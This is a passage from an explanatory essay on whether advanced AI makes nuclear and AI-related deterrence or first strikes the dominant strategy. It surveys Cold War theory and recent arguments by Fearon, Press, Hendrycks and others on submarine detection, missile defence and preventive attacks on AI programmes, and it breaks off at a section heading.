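# Does Advanced AI Make Deterrence or Striking First the Dominant Strategy?

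## Deterrence, preemption and preventive attack

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that the act would fail or do it more harm than good. The alternative is to strike first, before the adversary can attack or grows too strong to resist. Nuclear-armed states have mostly relied on deterrence since the 1950s, though some of their advisers argued for striking first. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument because some strategists expect it to give one state the power to disarm or dominate the rest, and rivals who share that expectation may not be willing to wait.

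### The basic terms

A state practises deterrence by denial when it makes an attack likely to fail. During the Cold War, the NATO allies kept large armies in West Germany so that Soviet planners could not count on a quick conquest. Under deterrence by punishment, an attack remains feasible but the state threatens to retaliate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when each aimed nuclear missiles at the other's cities. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), applies both approaches to AI: a government can harden and hide its AI facilities, or it can threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks them. He adds that a government can also reward a rival's restraint, for instance by sharing technology.

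Preemption is an attack on an adversary that the attacker believes is about to attack. In June 1967, for example, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran. Historians still dispute whether Egypt was going to attack, and such doubt is common in cases of preemption. A preventive attack comes earlier, when the adversary is not about to strike but the attacker expects it to be stronger later and would rather act now, by force, cyberattack or sabotage. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is the usual example. The motive comes from what political scientists call a commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself not to exploit power it will have later. Governments often describe preventive attacks as preemptive because an attack is easier to defend in public when the threat is imminent.

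Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. This definition is loose, and the editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues did not impose one on their contributors. Most contributors had in mind a system that does valuable work at or above the human level, across many tasks and with some autonomy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals fear that either could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

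### Two readings of the atomic bomb

Strategists had a similar argument in 1946 about the atomic bomb, a weapon that already existed. Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, had turned from sea power to the bomb within days of Hiroshima and started a book, *The Absolute Weapon*. In an essay partly reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he argues that an aggressor that destroyed its opponent's cities some hours before losing its own would win, but would still suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history. No victory would be worth those losses. He thought retaliation need not be certain to deter an aggressor, as long as the aggressor believed there was a good chance of it. The military had existed to win wars, but he concluded that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

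William Borden, a former US bomber pilot, published *There Will Be No Time* the same year and drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to Kirkus Reviews (1946), Borden thought that cities and industries no longer mattered in war, and that whoever eliminated the opponent's forces and stockpiles would win. He expected a dictatorship to start an atomic war unless the world federated voluntarily first. He therefore proposed scattering the stockpile among ships and naval bases and building an espionage service good enough to offset surprise.

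Brodie and Borden disagreed less than it seems. Brodie's conclusion had a condition that people who quote his famous line tend to omit. He wrote that the bomb would clearly encourage aggression if an aggressor could use it without fear of substantial retaliation, so he made a guaranteed ability to retaliate the first step in any American security programme. Borden was in effect describing a world in which that guarantee fails because the first strike hits the bombs meant for retaliation. Which of them was right depended on whether weapons could survive an attack, and in 1946 nobody had worked that out.

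### Surviving the first blow

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, took up the question a decade later. By then most Western writers believed that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, Wohlstetter (1958) called this balance precarious. He criticized the habit of counting the weapons each side had before a war instead of those left after the first attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the missiles to carry them, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would not survive to retaliate. Even if they were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters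 strong enough to stand just outside the bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving was on the order of one in a million.

According to Wohlstetter, a retaliatory force must meet six requirements. It must operate safely and affordably through years of peace, survive the enemy's attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An aggressor can study all six and attack the weakest. Wohlstetter distinguished a "strike-first" capability from a "strike-second" one and argued that only the second deters.

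The modern terms come from this distinction. A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy strikes first. A disarming first strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter wrote that if both sides could carry out a disarming first strike, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, whose only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis.

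In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that a weapon that can only kill civilians is reassuring because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. He saw the provocative weapons as those accurate enough to destroy missiles and bombers. He thought the United States should perhaps welcome undetectable missile submarines on both sides, and that the US Navy should search hard for a way to find submarines while hoping that no such way existed.

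He also showed that larger arsenals can be safer. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles to leave fewer than 100 from a force of 200, more than 800 for a force of 400, and more than 2,400 for a force of 800. This protection depends heavily on the chance that each incoming missile destroys its target. If better targeting raised it to nine in ten, 800 missiles fired at 800 would leave about 80, too few to retaliate adequately.

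### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Vulnerable weapons create a danger even between states that both want peace. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that he reused as a chapter of his book, sets out to find how. His illustration is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who has one too. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder means to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think that the householder thinks *he* means to shoot, and there is no obvious place for this to stop. Between states the chain runs as follows:

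1. Each side would rather have peace than win a war, but if war comes it would rather be the one to strike first.
2. Each knows there is some chance that the other will attack anyway, out of madness, by accident or from a hidden preference for war.
3. That chance gives each a motive to strike in self-defence.
4. Each sees that the other has this motive, and fears being struck by someone who is merely afraid.
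5. The new fear strengthens the motive to strike, the other side can see that as well, and so on.

Schelling used a simple game to test the intuition that a small suspicion between two sides must keep growing. Each side gets 1 if there is peace, *h* if it carries out a successful surprise attack, −*h* if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once.

| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
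|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | −*h* |
| **Attack** | *h* | 0 |

Let *P* be the chance that the other side attacks when it has no good reason to. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as *P* < 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5 and *P* at 0.2, for example, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. Both sides can work this out, and each knows that the other can. If *P* is below the limit for both, neither has reason to strike out of fear, and because each knows this, further layers of suspicion change nothing. If *P* is above the limit for even one side, the other will strike to forestall its attack, the first side will expect this, and both will attack. So for calculating players who know the odds, fear either has no effect on their choices or leads to war, rather than building up by degrees.

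The limit falls as *h* rises, which is why Wohlstetter's question matters so much. When a surprise attack gains little because the victim's weapons will survive it, *h* is small and peace can hold even if each side is very suspicious of the other. At *h* = 0.1, striking makes sense only if a side puts the chance of an unreasonable attack above 90 per cent, while at *h* = 0.9 anything over 10 per cent is enough. If winning is worth more than peace, so that *h* exceeds 1, attacking becomes a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a better result whatever the other side does. Both sides then attack and get 0, when they could have had 1. When *h* is below 1, neither choice dominates, and the better one depends on what each side believes about the other.

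The game assumes that both sides know *P* exactly, which no real government does. Schelling found that when decisions rest on imperfect warning, each side's fear can increase the other's after all. A radar crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that feels in greater danger will sensibly act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. That puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival does the same. Depending on how strongly each side reacts, the danger either levels off or keeps growing. Both would be safer if they required more evidence before launching, but they would struggle to enforce such an agreement because neither can see how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency. One of Schelling's suggestions was that the richer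 side might pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

### AI as a means of attack and AI as a target

Writers on AI and first strikes often conflate two questions: whether AI helps a state strike a rival's forces, and whether a state should strike a rival's AI programme before it matures.

When AI is the means of attack, Wohlstetter's and Schelling's analysis applies almost unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might erode a secure second strike: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, and missile defences that could stop whatever survived the first strike. Each of these raises *h* in Schelling's game. They also list weapons that would let one state subdue others without changing the nuclear balance, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure all at once. The political scientist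 James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI will make either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence possible.

An attack on a rival's AI is preventive because it comes months or years before any crisis. Its targets are data centres, power supplies, software or staff. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents from nuclear history. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to think the same way about a rival close to superintelligence, which they think would speed up all later military invention.

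The answers can differ. A strategist may be sure that AI will never find the submarines and still want to stop a rival's programme, for fear of the economic and conventional military power it could bring. Another may believe that missiles are becoming easier to find, and conclude that the remedy is to hide them better rather than attack data centres. The attacker's risks also differ. A disarming strike aims to remove the victim's ability to retaliate, whereas wrecking an AI programme leaves that ability intact. Anyone who attacks a nuclear power's AI programme therefore has to count on the victim's restraint, keep the attack small, or hope to avoid attribution, which means being identified as the attacker with enough confidence for the victim to respond.

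In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that leaders act on what they expect of the technology, whatever its real state. Even if a disarming strike with the help of AGI is technically impossible, the fear that a rival is about to become capable of one could still set off a preventive attack.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Brodie and Borden disagreed about nuclear weapons, which had a known purpose. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, and the same advances serve finance, medicine and war. A state assessing a rival's AI therefore has no single stockpile to count. Counting was difficult even with bombers. Wohlstetter found that the columnist Joseph Alsop had overstated the number of American strategic bomber bases in the NATO countries by more than a factor of ten.

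Most AI is also civilian. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology is specialised and its infrastructure is visible to outsiders, whereas the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Inspectors checking for a military AI programme would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. A preventive attack on a data centre could also disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on it.

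A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file and has enough chips can run it. Unlike plutonium, the file can be copied, so a thief can acquire in an afternoon what took its owner years to build, and copies may survive elsewhere after a laboratory is bombed. The chips, however, are physical and scarce, so an attacker can target them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the strategic importance of chips to that of uranium.

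Finally, no single test will show that advanced AI has arrived. The first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, proved that the bomb worked, and when the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, American aircraft picked up the debris within days. AI improves gradually, and experts may disagree for years about whether a given system counts as AGI. Sarah Kreps thinks this ambiguous period is the most dangerous, because governments can only guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might even be more stable. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that the speed of the race is itself dangerous, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security.

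Strategists have drawn four conclusions about how AI affects deterrence. Some hold that nuclear deterrence will survive AI because no system will be able to find and destroy a well-protected arsenal reliably enough to justify the risk of trying. Others argue that AI favours striking first because a state that waits may face a rival it can no longer resist. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of sabotage can deter states from seeking AI dominance. Under the regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes such a bid must expect its rivals to disable the project. Advocates of resilience and restraint would replace such threats with defences that let a state tolerate a rival's progress, and with agreements that give each side less reason to fear the other's.

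## The case that nuclear deterrence survives AI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI can make a disarming first strike reliable. He thinks much depends on this because he expects AGI to bring its owner wealth and better conventional weapons, but not the ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. He deliberately uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, because other writers have predicted military revolutions from all of them.

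### From a wrestling match to an auction

Fearon, following Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, not because the explosion was so large, as many people think. Before 1945 a state's safety from invasion depended on its forces and its allies, and in the long run on its population and wealth. A small, poor state with nuclear weapons can now do without most of these.

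North Korea is his main example. It has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 per cent of that of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade and depose the Kim regime as long as North Korea would have some weapons left to retaliate with. Despite its advantage, the United States has also not persuaded the regime to give up its nuclear programme. The example is imperfect because North Korea also avoided invasion for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, when it had an alliance with China and artillery in range of Seoul. Still, it shows that even a vast economic lead can give a country little leverage over a state that can retaliate.

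Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about winning. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side in effect bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, or by using a few weapons, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The outcome then depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. A country that AI had made ten times richer would be much stronger, but it would not necessarily bid higher.

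Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reach a similar view. In a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still has limited leverage over Russia on issues the Russians care about enough.

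Fearon argues that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence only by giving its owner either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. He complains that debates about superintelligence often resemble Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If one side may assume any ability that physics allows, no policy can help. So he looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do, such as predicting a coin toss that a general makes in private or forecasting the outcome of a complex event from information that nobody has collected. The one exception he admits is AI that could brainwash generals and heads of government. He has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

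### How close to perfect a first strike must be

Suppose a country keeps its nuclear weapons at 100 targets, counting each silo, truck-mounted launcher, submarine and bomber base as one. An attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each target, and the result at one does not change the odds at the others. The expected number of survivors is 100 × (1 − *p*), and the chance that nothing survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

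| Chance of destroying each target | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

If each weapon in a first strike destroys its target 95 per cent of the time, an excellent rate in ordinary warfare, an attack on 100 targets will leave five standing on average and has almost no chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is nearly one chance in ten that something survives, and a single survivor may be enough for a terrible retaliation. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

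The attacker also has to know how likely its strike is to succeed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and nobody can run one full trial against another country's arsenal. Fearon contrasts a first strike with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn from experience. A first strike would happen once and depend on thousands of uncertain steps. AGI might improve the simulations, but they would still rest on assumptions nobody could check, and Fearon does not see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

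### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos are fixed, and satellites photographed them long ago. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive by hiding, so an attacker would first have to use AI to find them.

Submarines are the harder of the two to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Winter-Levy told the podcast that nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide. He said AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, from magnetic detectors that sense a steel hull and from satellite radar that picks up a wake on the surface, while underwater drones followed whatever it found. He thought this would be very difficult across a whole ocean. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can send covert messages only over short distances,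 and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could destroy them.

The defender can also adapt by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home and guard those waters with their own sensor networks. Tom Stefanick, an analyst cited by Winter-Levy, worked through such moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Fearon reports a suggestion by his co-author Andrew Lim that if the oceans did become transparent, the nuclear powers could move submarines into large inland lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

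AI has better prospects against mobile launchers. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can look at, and machine learning is good at sorting images. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour for ten minutes after its last sighting can be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 310 square kilometres if roads allow it to go in any direction. An attacker that cannot narrow this down has to bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, which are limited in number. If AI cuts the delay to five minutes, the area shrinks to a quarter. But the defender can make the area four times larger by driving the launcher twice as fast.

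Other countermeasures are just as simple. Crews can hang netting over roads, park in tunnels, move under cloud and build dummy launchers, and in a crisis their government could shoot down some of the satellites. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that few of these measures require a state to keep up in AI. Crews can also choose each hiding place at random, by rolling dice, so that an enemy watching them in peacetime has no habits to learn, even with the best software.

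*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a US research project of the late 1980s that was meant to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The paper also drew on workshops that RAND held in 2017 with nuclear and AI specialists. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A second group included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing. That group thought states would always be able to fool such a tracker, because nearly all machine learning is open to this kind of manipulation. AI has advanced enormously since 2017, but states can use the new techniques to fool trackers as well as to improve them.

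Edward Geist, one of the two RAND researchers who wrote up those workshops, later made a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues that a disarming first strike needs sensor fusion, which combines the detections of many sensors into one picture of where every object is, and that this may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. A problem is intractable when the work grows so fast with its size that no feasible computer could finish it.

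Suppose two sensors each detect ten objects, and software has to work out which detections belong together. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair them, and a third sensor that also detects ten objects raises the number to about 13 trillion. With two sensors, algorithms can find the best match while skipping nearly all of the possibilities, but with three or more, no known method always finds it without the amount of computation growing explosively as objects are added. Every decoy increases the number of possible matches. More computing also can't recover the detail that separates a launcher from a dummy if the sensors never recorded it.

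Results of this kind concern exact answers in the worst case, and engineers often get good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in theory. Geist's claim is still somewhat persuasive here because an attacker needs nearly exact answers, and the defender can use decoys to push the problem towards its worst case. Winter-Levy said he did not know if he would go as far as Geist. Fearon calls Geist's claim stronger than his own, and most of Fearon's argument would hold without it because he needs only the attacker to be in doubt.

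### Attacking the command system

A state could also try to stop the order to fire instead of destroying the weapons. The nuclear command system consists of the sensors, command posts and communication links through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. In the United States it has more than 150 separate parts. AI would make little difference to some of them. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, and Winter-Levy noted that they would probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if an attacker knew where they were. He considered cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter, and also the hardest to assess.

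A successful cyberattack would break the independence assumption behind the table, because the surviving weapons all receive launch orders through the same system. In the table's first row, five targets survive on average and the chance of no retaliation is 0.6 per cent. If the attacker also has a chance *q* of blocking every launch order with one piece of malware, the chance of no retaliation becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.006. When *q* is one half, this is about 50 per cent. To match that by targeting alone, the attacker would have to destroy each target with 99.3 per cent reliability.

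A single fault that affects every strike can also ruin an attack. Suppose an attacker can destroy each of 100 targets with 99.9 per cent reliability if its tracking software has not been fooled, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has been. The chance of destroying every target falls from about 90 per cent to about 81 per cent, and better missiles alone could not raise it above 90 per cent.

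Defenders therefore try to prevent any single failure from cutting off all communications. Fearon expects them to rely more on air gaps, which physically separate critical computers from outside networks, and on random codes printed on paper for both sender and receiver. Malware can still cross an air gap. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. States can also run several networks on different software and frequencies, so that one flaw does not expose all of them.

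Some nuclear forces can retaliate without a live order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr for the same purpose. Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically, but according to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders seem to have rejected the fully automatic version and settled for one that passes launch authority to officers in the field. Either kind of system gives an attacker less reason to destroy the leadership.

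Disabling communications would also work only temporarily, as Fearon points out, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored. The malware would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the defender might discover it and take it for the start of a first strike. For the same reason, the attacker could not rehearse on the real network. Cyberattack looks more useful for delaying retaliation while missiles and submarine hunters attack the weapons, but the attacker would still have to solve the targeting problem.

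### Missile defence

A country with a perfect missile defence could strike first without having to find its enemy's weapons. The defence would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them all, usually in less than 30 minutes. Lalwani thought American defences would probably stop a lone missile but would do far worse against a barrage. Winter-Levy estimated that a system under discussion in Washington would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

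A defence that stopped 95 per cent of warheads would be far better than any in service today. If a single submarine escaped the first strike and fired 200 warheads, ten would still get through.

AI could help a defender tell real warheads from decoys and predict where a missile is going. But the software would have to train on data about enemy decoys, and the enemy controls what its missile tests reveal and can even stage misleading ones. Decoys are also generally cheaper than interceptors. Fearon adds that some weapons do not follow a predictable path, such as hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre in flight, and bombs that enter orbit briefly before coming down. An attacker worried that AI might hijack a missile in flight can program the missile before launch and cut off further contact, though Fearon admits that this is dangerous.

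A state whose missiles could not get past interceptors might deliver nuclear weapons another way. In 2015 Russian television showed a plan, apparently leaked on purpose, for a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself and destroy a coastal city. Russia now calls it Poseidon, and Geist and Lohn read it as a response to American missile defence and counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. Fearon also imagines states smuggling small bombs into a rival's territory in advance. He suggests that if traffickers can bring in huge quantities of drugs, a government could bring in a few bombs. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Hidden bombs would be a risky way to keep the peace, since their discovery could start a crisis, but they would make even a perfect missile shield worth much less than it cost.

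### The case for counterforce

Fearon assumes that a state has deployed its forces well. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think this is getting harder. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that technology is undermining hardening and concealment, the two traditional ways to protect an arsenal. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

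In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper for a Japanese defence symposium in December 2023, Press estimates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985. The same attack today would have about a 96 per cent chance, mainly because the typical miss has shrunk from 183 to about 120 metres. If 100 silos were attacked this way, about 4 would survive today, compared with 21 in 1985. Planners used to send no more than two missile warheads at each silo, since the first explosions could destroy warheads that arrived later. Press thinks better accuracy has largely removed this limit. If the shots are independent, a third warhead raises the chance of destroying each silo to about 99.2 per cent. On average, fewer than one of the 100 silos would then survive, and there would be a 45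 per cent chance that none did.

Greater accuracy can also reduce the number of civilians an attack kills. A leader who would never order an attack that killed tens of millions might consider one that killed far fewer. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so an attacker that halves its typical miss can use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. It can also detonate the warhead in the air, which produces little or no fallout, instead of on the ground. Press expects conventional weapons to become accurate enough to destroy some of these targets.

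Press bases his argument about hidden weapons on history and the direction of technology. He writes that at times during the Cold War the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its submarines were. A submarine force can thus change from the safest part of an arsenal to the most vulnerable without its owner knowing. He criticises sceptics for examining each new sensor separately, because real hunters combine many sensors, watch narrow passages and practise for years on actual patrols. Missile defences could then intercept the few weapons that survive. In the table's first row, a defence that stopped 80 per cent of the survivors would lower the chance of retaliation from each target from 5 to 1 per cent, if each surviving target fired one warhead. This would raise the chance of no retaliation at all from 0.6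 to 37 per cent.

In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. The objection identifies a real weakness, because the firmest numbers concern silos, which most strategists already regarded as the most exposed part of an arsenal. How well each side can track the other's submarines is secret, and Press himself says that outsiders cannot measure it. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But he denies that this ever gave the United States a disarming first strike, which would also have required destroying the silos and mobile launchers at the same time.

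Press and Fearon disagree less on the main question than their tone suggests. Like Fearon, Press believes that a state can build a survivable force. He thinks it can do so without a large build-up and without launching on warning (firing as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles). It needs a mix of hardened and mobile weapons, so that an attacker has to solve several different problems at once. He is mainly warning governments that assume their forces will survive, or that cut small arsenals further. Both arguments suggest that the American and Russian deterrents will last if the two countries maintain them. A country with a few dozen weapons of one or two types has much more to fear from the trends Press describes.

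They disagree more deeply about how much retaliation it takes to deter. Winter-Levy associates most academics with the view that a strike destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons is pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the United States. American governments have long preferred damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An attacker that aims only to limit damage does not need the last row of the table. How many cities a leader would risk is a political question that depends on the leader and the stakes. A leader who expects to be hit anyway may strike first even if the strike would work poorly.

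### If AI advances faster than the countermeasures

All the countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how quickly AI progress gives one state a military advantage with how quickly its rivals adapt. If the rivals adapt more slowly, their forces are vulnerable for a time.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible and keep it possible. Pimpale thinks that physics doesn't rule out such a strike and that it has only been too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold, because so much of that cost goes to engineers, testing and paperwork. The leading state could then afford satellites that search the oceans with radar and lasers, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors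 in orbit. The lagging state could add silos and submarines, but each might cost it more to build than it would cost the leader to counter.

He illustrates this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If the leader's interceptors fall to $100,000 while the laggard's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader spends a tenth as much as the laggard. But that requires a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make them as cheap as missiles, and the laggard could still add cheap decoys.

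Pimpale's evidence on costs also supports a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he finds that research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, while making and launching the products takes 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall to between a half and a third. For costs to fall to a tenth, as forecast, AI would also have to make production much cheaper. Pimpale argues that it could, since some production staff do office work and most of the price of many components comes from designing and testing them. The forecast may prove right, but it depends on AI transforming manufacturing as well as design.

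Interceptors and satellites in such numbers would also be visible for years before they were ready. Winter-Levy worries more about a breakthrough that nobody can see. If the leading state found a better way to analyse the images and signals it already collects, its rivals might not learn that their launchers had become easy to find, so they would have no reason to hang up netting or build decoys. This seems the most serious gap in Fearon's argument, which relies on defenders responding to a threat they know about. A state can partly close this gap by always taking the cheap precautions, even without evidence that it needs them.

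Even after a sudden advance in AI, an attacker's armed forces would need time to test the system and change their plans, and its leaders would have to trust it. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and if he did, he might not stake the country on a capability that nobody could test. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Even so, Lalwani said that a very fast advance could change the calculation. Bureaucracy slows defenders as well as attackers, so slow adoption of AI does not ensure that the defender will be ready first.

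### What Fearon concedes

Deterrence can survive and still become more dangerous. Fearon accepts that if AI weakens the ability of today's forces to strike back, states will compete to restore it, at considerable cost and risk. Winter-Levy gives examples of the risk: trucks carrying nuclear missiles have more accidents when they drive faster, and officers with authority to launch on their own might use it by mistake. Geist and Lohn found signs of such changes in Russia by 2018. Russian leaders, worried about their mobile missiles, were again investing in large silo-based missiles that they would have to launch during an attack or risk losing.

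Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely, even by a state whose chances of success AI had improved. He worries more that the reciprocal fear Schelling described could take hold in an intense crisis. A small improvement in the ability to strike first could sharpen that fear, and so could a leader's mistaken belief that such an improvement had occurred. He proposes making second-strike forces sturdier, which he thinks states can do.

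He also concedes that AI may help a state seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. With better targeting, China might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI that could break into an enemy's military networks and remove every intruder from its own side's might give conventional forces a large advantage, at least for a while. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because an attacking army has to cross open ground, where better sensors can detect it.

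But nobody can be sure in advance which territory is marginal. Fearon himself names Taiwan among the places that nuclear powers might care about enough to risk nuclear war. If AI made an invasion look easy, China could start one believing that the United States would not accept a high risk of nuclear war over the island, and find out during the war that it would.

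## The case that AI rewards striking first

The theory behind this position also comes from Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments ever fight. War destroys part of whatever the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep such a settlement. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell worked out how large and sudden a shift in power must be to cause a war in this way. Those who think AI rewards striking first expect it to bring a larger and faster shift than any before.

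### Why a declining state may attack

In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even a much stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, since a war would still have been costly, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans. Austrian and German leaders feared that this would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia had good reason to promise restraint if that would have removed the motive for attacking it. Once it was stronger, though, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, because Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

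In this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. Fearon gives the 1991 Gulf War as another example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the United States if it had dominated the oil market. War can also happen without any misunderstanding. The two sides may agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and each may know that the other wants to avoid war, so better intelligence and friendlier diplomacy would not be enough to solve the problem.

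### The condition for attacking

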